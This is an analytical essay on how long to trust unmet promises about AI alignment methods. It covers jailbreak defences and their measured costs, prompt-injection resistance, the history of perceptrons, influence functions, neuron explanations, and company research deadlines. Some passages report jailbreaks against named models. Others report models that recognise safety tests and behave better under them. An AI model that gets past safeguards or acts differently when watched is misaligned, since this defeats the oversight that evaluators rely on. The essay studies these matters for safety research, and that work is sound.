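The hours experts spend attacking a defence are also a less reliable measure of its strength than they were. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported the first automated attack to succeed against Constitutional Classifiers. People had previously spent more than 3,700 hours attacking them and found one fully successful attack. An automated attack still takes compute and many attempts, but it doesn't depend on how long an expert is willing to keep trying.

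Later in 2026, the institute's experts found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The trade publication CybersecAsia reports that finding the jailbreak took hours, and that OpenAI added further detection systems to GPT-5.6. It also reports that Amazon researchers jailbroke Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 soon after its release. After a temporary shutdown, Anthropic brought the model back with a new classifier, which it said blocked that particular exploit more than 99% of the time.

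The strongest recent result for defenders comes from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, which ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports finding no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that finding one with the same tools would cost over $14,000. The estimated cost was less than $300 each for the other two models, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The tests recombined known techniques and held some back, so FAR.AI calls the result a lower bound on the models' vulnerabilities and warns that an expert who adapts to a model can probably find far more.

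Developers now report tests against adaptive attackers too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, released in September 2026, refused far more often than its predecessors on a fixed set of jailbreak prompts. Attacker models had written those prompts to get past earlier GPT models, so the older models were bound to do badly. A more informative test used attackers that respond to the model's answers, and counted a defence as successful only if the model resisted every attempt. Astra improved on that test as well, even though OpenAI had not trained it against those attackers, but OpenAI built both the attackers and the defence. The improvement came with a small increase in wrongly refused biology requests, from 1.1% to 2.2%.

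### When is a higher cost enough?

Raising the effort an attack takes from ten minutes to seven hours is a great improvement, but it doesn't fulfil a promise to prevent the attack. Redwood wanted a classifier that almost never failed, and Zou and colleagues wrote of removing a model's ability to produce harmful output. The aim has since become more modest. For biological misuse, OpenAI now relies on refusals, blocks and bans to create "meaningful friction". That is an honest aim, and defenders have partly achieved it, but it is misleading to cite a 40-fold rise in effort as evidence for the older, stronger promise.

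Friction works best when the attacker needs many answers and the company can see the attempts. Someone making a biological weapon would probably need help at many stages, and every failed attempt gives the company a chance to notice and ban the account. The testers of Anthropic's last design made 198,000 attempts and found one high-risk attack. A stranger could hardly make that many attempts unnoticed.

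Making attacks harder can also give governments and companies time to prepare, for instance by fixing software before attackers can exploit it. The institute uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when defenders learn of a dangerous capability and when criminals can easily use it.

Much of this depends on how quickly developers repair their systems. An expert has to spend the seven hours only once and can then publish the method. The ten-minute jailbreak in the institute's comparison used a weakness that was already public. A company that hosts its model can patch it within days, but nobody can patch copies of an open model that people have already downloaded.

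Making attacks harder protects much less where one success does serious damage. In OpenAI's tests with instructions hidden in web pages and documents, Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt had the same independent 0.21% chance of working, an attacker would have a 19% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts and an 88% chance in 1,000. Real attempts are not independent, but a system that reads thousands of untrusted pages a day gives attackers many chances. An assistant that can move money needs other protections, such as limits on what it may do without a person's approval.

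Attackers can also switch to a less protected model. Raising the cost of breaking one model to $14,000 does little for public safety if they can break another with similar abilities for $58, FAR.AI's estimate for Grok 4.5 across every subject it tested. FAR.AI says developers already know how to fix every weakness it found, so the easiest gains now may come from companies copying defences their competitors already use.

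## When has waiting for scale or a better version paid off before?

Most promises about jailbreak defences are less than three years old, so it is too early to tell whether waiting helps. Other areas of AI research have longer records, and in some of them a method that critics had dismissed later succeeded.

### Perceptrons and the missing training rule

The longest wait was for neural networks. In the late 1950s, Frank Rosenblatt built the perceptron, a machine that, like a linear probe, outputs yes if a weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold. It learned from examples but could not learn some simple rules.

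One of these is "exactly one of the two inputs is on". Each input alone has to push the total over the threshold t, so w₁ > t and w₂ > t. With both inputs off, the total is 0 and the answer must be no, so t ≥ 0. With both inputs on, the total is w₁ + w₂ > 2t ≥ t, so the machine answers yes when it should answer no.

A middle layer of "hidden" units solves this, because a hidden unit can respond when both inputs are on and cancel the "yes" output. These networks were hard to train because the known rules adjusted a unit's weights by comparing its output with the right answer, and nobody knew the right answer for a hidden unit.

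Minsky and Papert (1969), in *Perceptrons*, proved limits that also apply to much larger machines. For example, no perceptron whose feature detectors each cover only a small region can tell whether a drawing is in one piece. They also wrote that hundreds of projects had generally disappointed, and that more size and running time rarely helped much. They had no theorem about learning in networks with hidden layers, only an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile", and they called confirming or rejecting that judgement an important research problem. Olazaran (1991) examines the judgement closely in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*.

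Rosenblatt's colleague David Block made the promise in a 1970 review of the book. He objected that the machines in it were not typical perceptrons. He wrote that four-layer ones might be "rich in behavioral possibilities, once the mathematical tools become available", but did not say when that would be.

The tools arrived 16 years later, in 1986, when Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams published backpropagation. They replaced the all-or-nothing threshold with a smooth curve, so that a small change in any weight makes a small change in the output. They then passed the output's error back through the connections. Suppose an output unit gives 0.6 when it should give 1. Its error signal is the shortfall times the slope of the curve at that point, or 0.4 × (0.6 × 0.4) = 0.096. A hidden unit with an output of 0.5 that feeds it through a weight of 2 has an error signal of 0.096 × 2 × (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.048.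 Training can then use the error signals of all the units to adjust every weight.

So Block was right that networks with more layers could learn, but time alone contributed little to that result. Rosenblatt had described passing errors backwards in 1962, under almost the same name. Paul Werbos developed an equivalent technique in the 1970s and suggested it for multilayer networks, without success. The neural network researcher Terrence Sejnowski told Olazaran that the smooth curve looks like a very small change but that "mathematically it's like night to day".

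It's less clear whether the hardware was ready, and commenters on the forum post *the perceptron controversy* disagree. One estimates that a 1960s-style array of magnetic cores could have trained TD-Gammon, a backgammon network from the 1990s, in a day or so. Another, a computer engineer, thinks such hardware would have been far too expensive.

The argument then turned to larger problems. Rumelhart's team wrote that backpropagation "leads to solutions in virtually every case". In the expanded 1988 edition of *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert pointed out that a small network had needed 45,200 training trials to learn whether an even or odd number of its four inputs were on, and they expected such methods to do worse on bigger problems. This objection took longer to answer. According to Bottou's (2017) foreword to a reissue of the book, neural network research died a second time and reappeared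 two decades later as deep learning. Scale mattered a great deal this time, because the successful networks had far more data and computing power.

The 1969 theorems still hold, but the two judgements about systems that nobody had yet built or trained at scale were wrong. Critics of today's methods make similar judgements whenever they go beyond what they have proved.

### Promises that researchers stopped waiting for

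Some of Rosenblatt's contemporaries had given up before the book appeared. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford spent the early 1960s looking for a way to train more than one layer. Widrow told Olazaran that they "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded". By about 1966 they had moved their learning rule to antennas and other signal-processing problems, and engineers later used it to cancel echoes on telephone lines and speed up modems. A neural network group at Stanford Research Institute lost its funding around the same time and turned to robotics.

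Widrow's decision looks good even though the promise came true, because the group would have had to wait another 20 years and its rule was useful elsewhere in the meantime. Rosenblatt kept going with Tobermory, a machine meant to see, hear and speak, but he died in 1971 without finding the money for a large perceptron project.

Supporters of symbolic AI, which represents knowledge as explicit symbols and rules, also made a promise, but it went unfulfilled. Their approach had an advantage in the 1980s, when DECtalk, a rule-based program that read English text aloud, outperformed NETtalk, a backpropagation network that its developers had built in a summer. When Olazaran interviewed Minsky after neural networks had revived, Minsky answered that a network's success at some task doesn't mean a symbolic system can't do it. Olazaran reads this as a request for more time. Researchers continued to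 work on symbolic AI for decades, but the leading systems for speech, vision and language are now neural networks. Many other kinds of software still use rules, so the promise failed only for the tasks on which the two approaches had competed.

### Influence functions

Influence functions estimate which training examples made a model behave as it does. The exact method is to remove one example, retrain the model and see what changes, but nobody can do that for millions of examples. The shortcut is a score for each pair of a training example z and a test example z′:

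I(z, z′) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here ∇L is the slope of the loss on one example as the model's weights change, and H describes how the average training loss curves.

For example, suppose a model has a single weight, set to the average of ten numbers. The average is 5, and one of the numbers is 15. By the same mathematics, removing the 15 should lower the average by (15 − 5)/10 = 1, to 4. The true new average is 35/9, or about 3.89. The estimate is close because the loss is a simple bowl with one lowest point, which is not true of deep networks.

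Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, compared influence-function estimates with the results of actual retraining. On handwritten digits, for the test image with the highest loss, the rank correlation between the two was 0.87 for a network with 2,600 parameters, 0.51 for one with 44,000 and 0.22 for the 50-layer ResNet-50. A correlation of 1 would mean that the estimates put the training examples in the right order. On ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training images, the correlation was below 0.15. The team called for better estimators.

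The test was part of the problem, because training the ImageNet model slightly longer on all its data changed the loss on one test image by 0.679, which could easily hide the effect of removing a single training image. In 2023, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues still considered the reason for the fragility unclear, and in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* they re-examined the procedures researchers had used to check the estimates.

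In the same year, Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic applied influence functions to language models with up to 52 billion parameters, about 2,000 times as many as ResNet-50. They used a better approximation of H, but the method's recovery came partly from a change in what it estimated. Bae and colleagues had shown in 2022 that the usual fixes for deep networks shift the estimate away from the effect of removing an example and retraining.

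*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) was the first proper test of whether the examples the method picked out of a language model's training data were the relevant ones. It used small models trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens.

1. They removed from the training data every sentence they could find with some property, such as a grammatical construction or a particular fact.
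2. They trained one model on all the data and another on what was left.
3. They kept the test questions that only the first model got right, so that the removed sentences were probably responsible.
4. They checked how many of the ten training sentences with the highest influence scores came from the removed set.

The share reached 86% for sentences such as "There are few cars", but it was 30% for reflexives ("The boy hurt himself") and at most 51% for two other constructions. For facts, it was at most 35%. With the model trained on Wikipedia, about two-thirds of the top sentences for facts mentioned only one of the two things that the fact connects, such as Paris but not France.

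The baseline was BM25, a standard keyword search that uses no information about the model. It found the reflexives perfectly, tied on one construction and did worse on the rest. It also did worse on facts, but the comparison put it at a disadvantage, and its results improved substantially when Sindlinger and colleagues searched for the correct statement alone. Earlier work on larger models had found keyword search better at retrieving texts that state a fact.

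Six years after the negative finding, the promise of better estimators has been partly kept. Influence functions now run on large models and often point to relevant text, but keyword search still does as well or better on some of the same tasks. Independent checks also take a lot of compute. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) needed about 5,700 GPU-hours to validate its attributions by retraining. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone could choose whichever attribution method supports the claim they already want to make.

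### Automatic explanations of neurons

In May 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to explain all 307,200 neurons (single units) of an older model, GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 read texts marked with a neuron's activations and wrote a short explanation. It then used only the explanation to predict the neuron's activations on other text, and the explanation was scored by how well the predictions matched the real activations. More than 1,000 neurons had explanations that scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority of explanations scored poorly.

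The team expected better explainers to raise the scores, and had some evidence for this. More capable models had written better explanations, and people still did slightly better than GPT-4. But people also did badly, and the technique worked worse on larger models.

The scores did rise over about a year and a half. In 2024, the research group Transluce trained a model with only 8 billion parameters specifically to describe neurons, and by automatic scores its descriptions were about as good as those of human experts. The special training achieved this without a larger explainer.

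But the scores turned out to mean less than people had hoped. Later in 2023, Huang and colleagues examined the explanations that GPT-4 had been most confident about and found that even these had high error rates, and that the neurons had little or no causal effect on the concepts the explanations named. Heap and colleagues later raised the same doubt when they found that explanations of autoencoder latents score about as well on language models with random weights as on trained ones. A better explainer also can't write a short, accurate description of a neuron that responds to several unrelated things. By 2024, several members of the OpenAI team had moved on from explaining neurons to sparse autoencoders. Scores did rise as promised, but the explanations have not let developers audit whole models for safety, as people had hoped.

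### Tasks on which larger models did worse

Sometimes scale itself seems to cause the failure. In 2022 and 2023, McKenzie and colleagues ran a contest to find tasks on which larger language models did worse than smaller ones. One of the 11 winning tasks told the model to redefine π as 462 and then asked for its first digit. Larger models were more likely to stick to what they had learned and answer 3.

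Wei and colleagues at Google ran the same 11 tasks on models of up to 540 billion parameters, trained with five times as much compute as the models in the contest. Performance fell and then recovered at the largest sizes on six tasks, improved throughout on one, and kept falling on four. Showing the model a worked example also helped.

This was the quickest resolution of all, because Google already had the larger model. The first reversals appeared within months of the first prizes. A researcher who hears that scale will fix a failure should therefore first ask whether anyone has run the test on the largest existing model. Extrapolating the downward trend would have given the wrong prediction for most of the tasks, but scale did not fix four of them.

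### Why these cases can't show how often waiting pays

People tell the story of the perceptron because neural networks came back. A historian writing in 1980 would probably have listed neural networks among AI's failures, if they mentioned them at all. Olazaran notes that early research on brains and machines produced many approaches, of which symbolic AI and neural networks were probably the two most powerful, and calls for more studies of what became of the others. Supporters of those other approaches may well have asked for more time too, but few people remember whether they got it.

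Suppose five abandoned methods eventually recovered. That would justify a lot of patience if six methods had been abandoned, but almost none if 500 had. A history of only those five wouldn't show how many had been abandoned.

The winning side also shapes how a field's history is told. Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, argued that the familiar account, in which Minsky and Papert proved that neural networks were hopeless, came out of the rise of symbolic AI. People then rewrote that account after neural networks revived. Papert complained about the new version in an essay that Daily Papert republished as *One AI or Many?*, describing it as a romantic story with fairytale resonances. Both versions mostly reflect who was winning when they were written, so they are poor evidence about whether patience pays off.

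Only the contest tasks avoid much of this problem. The organisers fixed the list of 11 before anyone knew which would recover, so it includes the failures as well as the successes. Six of the 11 recovered, which is a real rate, but only for one kind of fault and one jump in scale. Estimating how often promises about alignment methods come true would require a similar list that records each promise when someone makes it.

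## How fast should confidence fall while a promise goes unmet?

Nobody has kept a list of promises about alignment methods, so researchers have to judge each unmet promise without knowing how often such promises come true. Philosophers of science faced a similar problem in the 1970s, when they argued about how long scientists may keep defending a theory that keeps failing.

### The dispute over time limits

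Part of Popper's complaint in *The New Promissory Materialism* was that materialists set no deadline for their predicted victory. In his paraphrase, they expected to win soon enough, though "perhaps not even during the life span of the present generation". They had not tried to base this forecast on a survey of recent brain research, so it also lacked evidence.

Imre Lakatos, a philosopher strongly influenced by Popper, was more patient. In *Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, he judged whole research programmes, each a series of theories sharing a core that its supporters refuse to give up. When a test fails, supporters keep the core and change the assumptions around it. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019) describes the same habit among researchers committed to one type of model, who may blame a failure on too little computing power or data.

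For Lakatos, a research programme progresses if its changes lead to new predictions, some of which come true. It degenerates if it only explains results after the fact. But a degenerating programme can recover, so he set no point at which scientists must abandon it. *String Theory and General Methodology; a Reciprocal Evaluation* (2009) points out that these rules let people defend either giving up or carrying on as rational.

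Feyerabend replied in *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* that a standard of this kind has practical force only with a time limit, because otherwise nobody knows when to apply it. But supporters can object to any limit by asking, "if you are permitted to wait, why not wait a little longer?"

Lakatos answered that judging a programme is different from telling scientists what to do. They may stick with a failing programme if they admit its poor record, because "what is irrational is to deceive oneself about the risk". Yet he also wanted journals to reject their papers and foundations to refuse them money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* points out that funders who follow this advice may end a programme that would have recovered, but if they ignore it, the standard can't be enforced.

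The entry also gives an embarrassing example from 1974, when one of Lakatos's followers argued, with his encouragement, that the programme that attributed group differences in IQ scores to environment was degenerating. Thirteen years later, James Flynn reported large differences between generations of the same populations, which heredity could not explain, and the environmental programme took the lead.

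### Confidence without a cut-off

Much of the dispute disappears if we treat confidence as a number that falls gradually rather than a verdict that changes on a certain day. In *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994) worked out how fast confidence should fall in everyday cases, such as looking for a letter in a desk or waiting for a bus that may have stopped running.

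Suppose that a method has a chance p of working at some time within N years, and that success is equally likely in each of those years. After t years without success, the chance that it will still work in time is

p(1 − t/N) ÷ (1 − pt/N)

Suppose p = 0.6 and N = 5. Of 100 such promises, 40 will never come true and 60 will, 12 of them in each year. After two years, 24 have come true and 76 have not. Another 36 of those 76 will come true, so each has a 36/76, or 47%, chance. The top of the formula counts the promises that will still come true, and the bottom counts all those still unmet.

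Confidence falls from 60% to 55%, 47%, 38% and 23% over the first four years that the promise goes unmet, then to zero at the end of the fifth. The evidence against the promise is therefore weak after one year but strong after four.

People find this hard. None of the 61 students Falk and colleagues tested gave a fully correct set of numbers. Two-thirds of the answers assumed that some probability stayed constant. One student insisted that the letter had an 80% chance of being in the desk, "and that's it!", however many drawers were empty. The same mistake would keep confidence in the promise at 60% for five years. Other students subtracted a fixed amount for each empty drawer, which would put it at 12% after four years instead of 23%.

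The chance of success in the next year, however, rises from 12% at the start to 14%, 16%, 19% and 23%, because the remaining probability is spread over fewer years. A supporter who says that success is closer than ever may therefore be right, even as the promise becomes less likely overall. So Feyerabend's question has some force, but only until the deadline.

The formula doesn't determine what p should be. After four years, someone who began at 90% would still be at 64%, while someone who began at 30% would be at 8%. But both reach zero after five years, so agreeing on a date eventually settles their disagreement, even if they can't agree on a starting point.

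### Late successes and missing dates

Some methods need years of groundwork, so an early failure is only weak evidence against them. The formula can allow for this by replacing t/N with F, the share of eventual successes that people expected to have happened by now. In the second column of the table, years one to five account for 5%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 60% of eventual successes.

The last column has no end date. A method that can work has a 20% chance of succeeding each year until it does, however long that takes. Falk and colleagues compared this to a professor so absent-minded that she forgets which drawers she has already searched.

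| Years without success | Evenly spread over five years | Mostly in the fifth year | No end date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 55% | 59% | 55% |
| 2 | 47% | 57% | 49% |
| 3 | 38% | 55% | 43% |
| 4 | 23% | 47% | 38% |
| 5 | 0% | 0% | 33% |

Someone who expected a late success has lost little confidence after three years. That is reasonable if they stated this expectation at the start and had a reason for it, but much less reasonable if they came up with it in the third year. Without an end date, confidence is still 14% after ten years and never reaches zero. The chance of success in the next year also falls, from 12% to 8% after four years, so supporters who set no date can't argue that success is closer than ever.

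Supporters may also extend the deadline from five years to ten once the first five have passed. Starting again at 60% would ignore five years of evidence. Someone who had at first thought five and ten years were equally plausible deadlines would now be at 27%, and someone who had ruled out ten years would be at zero.

Usually nobody knows the yearly chance either. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) treated the arrival of human-level AI as a yearly toss of a coin with unknown bias. Fifty-six years without success nearly rule out a 10% yearly chance, which would produce such a long run of failures only 0.3% of the time, but they do almost nothing to rule out a 0.5% yearly chance.

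The same reasoning applies to a method that is equally likely to have a 20% chance of success each year, a 2% chance, or no chance at all. After ten failed years, the chance that it will ever work falls only from 67% to 48%, but the chance that it will work in the next five years falls from 26% to 8%. A promise that some version will work "eventually" can therefore stay plausible long after success in the next few years has become unlikely.

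### Years that should count for less

A searcher can also open the right drawer and miss the letter, and Falk and colleagues noted that a model of real desks should allow for this. If the search has only a 50% chance of noticing a success in the year it is there to find, confidence in the five-year promise is 47% after four years without a success and 43% after five. Alignment research often resembles this kind of search. For example, the team that got poor results from GPT-4 debaters thought it might not have tuned the debaters' instructions enough.

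Branahl (2024), in *Stagnant Lakatosian Research Programmes*, goes further, with modern physics in mind. Branahl calls a programme stagnant if it cannot be tested for years because the experiments are out of reach, and argues that it deserves neither credit nor blame until it can be tested. The label covers only a shortage of experiments, because scientists can still work on improving the theory in the meantime.

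Cost is a fair excuse for some unmet promises about debate, since few groups outside large companies can afford to train big models as debaters. It doesn't excuse a promise that supporters could test with public data and a few hours of computing. If no result from such a test appears for two years, someone may well have run it and not published a disappointing answer. Confidence should fall in that case, though more slowly than after a published failure.

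### Ten variants and one lucky result

Supporters usually keep trying new variants, and each try is another chance for a useless one to pass by luck. If the test wrongly passes a useless variant 5% of the time, the chance that at least one of ten useless variants passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

This changes how much a success should raise confidence. Suppose the promise has fallen to 23% after four years, and that a working method always passes the test. If the team tried one variant and it passed, confidence should rise to 86%. If the team tried ten and reports that one passed, confidence should rise only to 43%, because at least one of ten variants of a hopeless method would pass 40% of the time.

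The calculation treats the ten results as independent. Variants of one method are similar, so their lucky results would often coincide, and the true figure is somewhat lower than 40%. But the number of tries should include unpublished ones and those by other teams, which readers usually can't count. Choosing among benchmarks also makes a false win more likely. A useless design scored on eight independent benchmarks has a 34% chance of at least one false win.

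Testing the winning variant again on data that played no part in choosing it would fix this. If it passed again, the 43% would rise to 94%. HiPACE did something like this with its revised measure of merged concepts, but VINC-S, a successor to contrast-consistent search, did not retest its best settings this way.

### Faults that successors inherit

If ten variants of a method fail because of the same fault, the tenth failure adds almost no evidence beyond the first. Confidence in the next variant should then depend on whether it is likely to share that fault.

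Shrinkage in sparse autoencoders was an engineering fault, because designers could remove or bypass the penalty that caused it and keep the rest of the method. Contrast-consistent search had an identification failure: its objective did not distinguish the right answer from many wrong ones, however large the model. An incentive failure is similar, except that training rewards the wrong behaviour. The debate critic learned to condemn every solution because its reward encouraged it to, and a more capable critic would probably do so more effectively.

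An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose researchers start 60% confident in an approach, and an ordinary engineering fault turns up in the first versions of 80% of sound approaches and all unsound ones. Finding such a fault should lower their confidence only to 55%. Now suppose the fault is an objective that fails to single out the right answer, and that 20% of sound approaches and all unsound ones begin with it. Finding that fault should lower confidence from 60% to 23%, as much as four years of waiting did in the first example.

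Researchers can be wrong about which kind of fault they have found. Minsky and Papert were wrong about networks with more layers, and feature absorption seemed built into autoencoders until the Matryoshka loss reduced it. Backpropagation, which made multilayer networks practical to train, and the Matryoshka loss both changed the training method rather than enlarging the old system. Confidence should therefore fall mainly in successors that keep the faulty objective or reward.

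A successor that changes the objective deserves a fresh evaluation, and Lakatos offers a useful test. The change should correctly predict something new as well as explain away the old failure. Cluster normalisation partly repaired contrast-consistent search but has not passed this test, because it barely helped on a later dataset with a new distraction.

### What patience costs

Feyerabend mocked open-ended waiting, but he also gave good reasons for it. A new theory depends on other sciences, which may lag behind. There was no reason to expect a correct theory of telescopic vision to arrive at the same time as Copernicus's astronomy, so early evidence against Copernicus could have come from bad optics. Experiments can mislead too. Physicists needed about 25 years to explain the odd readings D. C. Miller got when he repeated the Michelson–Morley experiment, which had looked for effects of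 the Earth's motion on light. H. A. Lorentz, one of the leading physicists of the time, gave up trying long before that.

Giving a failing method more time also often takes few people and little money. If the method needs one more good idea, five people may be nearly as likely to find it as fifty. If its supporters think it needs a larger model, they can wait for companies to build one for other reasons, then rerun the old test with very little work. Refusing all funding to a failing programme, as Lakatos suggested, would save little money in these cases and could end work on a method that would have recovered.

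When the promised version needs its own large training runs, it should be compared with the best alternative use of the same researchers and computing time. A 23% chance of success is worth pursuing if nothing better is available, but not if the same people would have a 40% chance of an equally useful result elsewhere. Falk and colleagues add that the costs and benefits of continuing can change during the search, so a decision to continue needs reviewing even if the odds stay the same.

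A deadline set by the problem itself is the best reason for impatience. Suppose a method has a 60% chance of working within ten years, spread evenly over that time, and a developer needs it within three. The chance that it will be ready in time is 18%, and after two years without success it falls to 7%. The chance that it will work by the end of the ten years is still 55%, so a supporter could honestly say that it will probably work, but the developer would still need a different plan.

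## What expiry dates and milestones have researchers set, and how should one be written?

A few AI companies have publicly set deadlines for alignment research, but most of these deadlines were too vague for outsiders to check.

### OpenAI's four-year plan

In July 2023, OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. The team's goal, stated in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), was to solve within four years the core technical problems of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI promised to use 20% of the computing power it had secured by then for this work. The team planned to build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a person, then use huge amounts of computing power to scale up its work.

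This promise was unusually complete. OpenAI set a date and a budget, and specified in a footnote that it would have to convince machine learning and safety researchers that it had solved the problem. The company also admitted that it might fail.

The computing budget was the first part of the promise to fail. In May 2024, after Sutskever and Leike had left, OpenAI closed the team and moved its remaining members, about 25 people, to other work. Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn (2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*) that its computing power had never come close to 20% and that managers routinely rejected its requests for extra chips. OpenAI did not respond to a request for comment.

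One of these people said nobody had defined how to count the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, or 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and most of it in the fourth. Under the third reading, OpenAI could have given the team very little until mid-2026 and still claimed to be on schedule. The company reviewed its computing budgets every quarter, so it could easily have published the team's share each time.

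The research deadline is July 2027, so that part of the promise has not formally expired. It still deserves little credit because OpenAI closed the team and, by these accounts, never supplied the computing power that was supposed to make the goal achievable.

### Anthropic's vague goal and its precise one

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company wanted research into the inner workings of AI models to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei also bet that researchers would have a dependable "MRI for AI" within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. The 2027 goal reflected a worry that extremely capable AI systems could arrive in 2026 or 2027.

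The 2027 goal does not include a test. Amodei mentioned kinds of problems, such as deception and power-seeking, but without a set of cases to count, nobody can work out whether a tool detects "most" problems. The date is also ambiguous, since "by 2027" could mean the start or the end of the year.

Anthropic had made real progress by December 2026. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced a method that describes a model's activations in ordinary sentences. According to the research digest *AI Safety at the Frontier*, checks using this method before the release of Claude Opus 4.6 showed that the model sometimes recognised a test without writing that it had.

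But the team doesn't sound close to finishing. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding neural networks, towards work that should help with safety now or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which Lindsey thinks makes it more urgent to improve and evaluate tools that read activations. On the strict reading of the date, Anthropic has less than a month left and will probably miss the goal, but without an agreed test the company could dispute that.

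Anthropic has also written a much better promise. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records a goal set on 19 February 2026, with a target date of 1 January 2027. Anthropic would build an internal method for finding jailbreaks that got past its chemical and biological weapons classifiers. A report would compare the method's findings with a baseline of everything that the hundreds of people in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for jailbreaks, had found together.

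Anthropic declared the goal complete on 6 October, almost three months early. It had built an automated system and compared it with bounties it ran on its biological weapons classifiers between April and September. The main weakness of this promise is that Anthropic chose the goal, built the system and judged the result itself. Still, an outsider disputing the claim would know what evidence to ask for.

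### Google DeepMind's change of priorities

Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had put a lot of work into sparse autoencoders, set a test for them but no date. Before its project on detecting harmful requests, the team reasoned that if autoencoders were eventually going to help with ambitious tasks, they should already make something new possible. It would also have taken nearly matching a simpler tool as a good sign, provided the autoencoder worked in a different way.

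The autoencoders performed worse than linear probes, and in March 2025 the team gave basic autoencoder research a lower priority. Smith and colleagues wrote that they would not have changed course because of this result alone, but other teams had also found autoencoders disappointing for steering models and for removing knowledge from them. They would consider returning to this research if they found an especially important and tractable direction, or if someone made significant progress on the core faults.

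They did not say what would count as significant progress. Matryoshka autoencoders had already made progress on absorption, but evidently not enough. A clearer condition would have specified the harmful-request test and the score on it that would bring them back.

Later that year, the team turned this experience into general advice in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The paper recommends that researchers choose a long-term goal that matters for safety and a proxy task that tracks that goal and can be measured on today's models. A proxy task is good enough if success on it would convince the researchers that they had made progress on the goal.

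Reconstruction error did not meet this requirement. For much of 2024, the team worked on making autoencoders reconstruct activations more accurately, but nobody knew how accurate a useful autoencoder needed to be. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) said of the first half of that year, "I honestly don't think I learned that much".

The team's favourite example of a good proxy task came from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% on tests for misaligned behaviour, apparently because it recognised them as tests. Researchers took the difference between its activations on two prompts, one about being tested and one about talking to a real user, and subtracted this from its activations during the tests. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. This simple method worked at least as well as autoencoders.

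The team recommends a time limit for open-ended work and aims for two weeks itself. Researchers then look for a proxy task that would confirm what they have found. If they can't find one, they should normally try something else, and they should extend the deadline at most once. The team allows longer for work with slower feedback, such as developing new architectures. It wants its research to be useful within about ten years, and especially values work that could be useful within two to five, in case very capable AI arrives soon.

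Two weeks is a sensible limit for a single line of exploration, but far too short to judge a whole method. The team spent more than a year on autoencoders before it scaled back that work.

### Objections from researchers who favour longer bets

Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on TopK autoencoders, argued in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that researchers should keep trying to fully understand neural networks. Future AI systems will probably differ a lot from current ones, and developers who know why a safety method works are more likely to predict when it will stop working. Gao thinks many pragmatic methods will definitely break eventually, and that their supporters are hoping they last long enough.

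Gao argues that ambitious research has good milestones of its own. For example, researchers can replace a model's activations with what their explanations predict and check whether the model still performs well. They can also measure how small a part of a model explains a behaviour. In 2022, the best explanation of one simple behaviour involved more than two dozen attention heads (components that move information between words) with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels in total. Gao's team has since explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But the comparison is uneven, because the team trained new models to be easy to understand, while the earlier work explained an existing model.

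A commenter on Gao's post defended an even longer horizon, arguing that an agenda is promising if it could lead somewhere after ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of help from AI, even if its results look very limited now. Another doubted that anyone could fully understand a large model and disliked arguments based on how good it would be to have something that is probably impossible. Gao's post includes a more concrete target, a fully interpretable version of GPT-1 (OpenAI's small language model from 2018), but no date for it.

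Other critics worry about the proxy tasks. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* agrees with the general approach but objects that researchers might not notice when a proxy task stops tracking the real goal. Google DeepMind's team advises people to attack their own proxies, and the review asks when, how and by whom this should be done. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that once researchers score themselves on changing a model's behaviour, they pursue that at the expense of understanding. Its example is natural language autoencoders, whose explanations can be wrong and can't be traced to the part of an activation that produced them.

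AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) argued that more than a decade of work had produced almost no returns, and that funding should reflect that record. The later steering result on Claude Sonnet 4.5 counts somewhat against this argument, although it used one of the simplest methods available.

Google DeepMind's team concedes that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs and wants part of the field to keep doing it. So the two sides mostly disagree about how much of the field should pursue long bets. A ten-year bet can have yearly checks, as long as they measure progress toward the goal.

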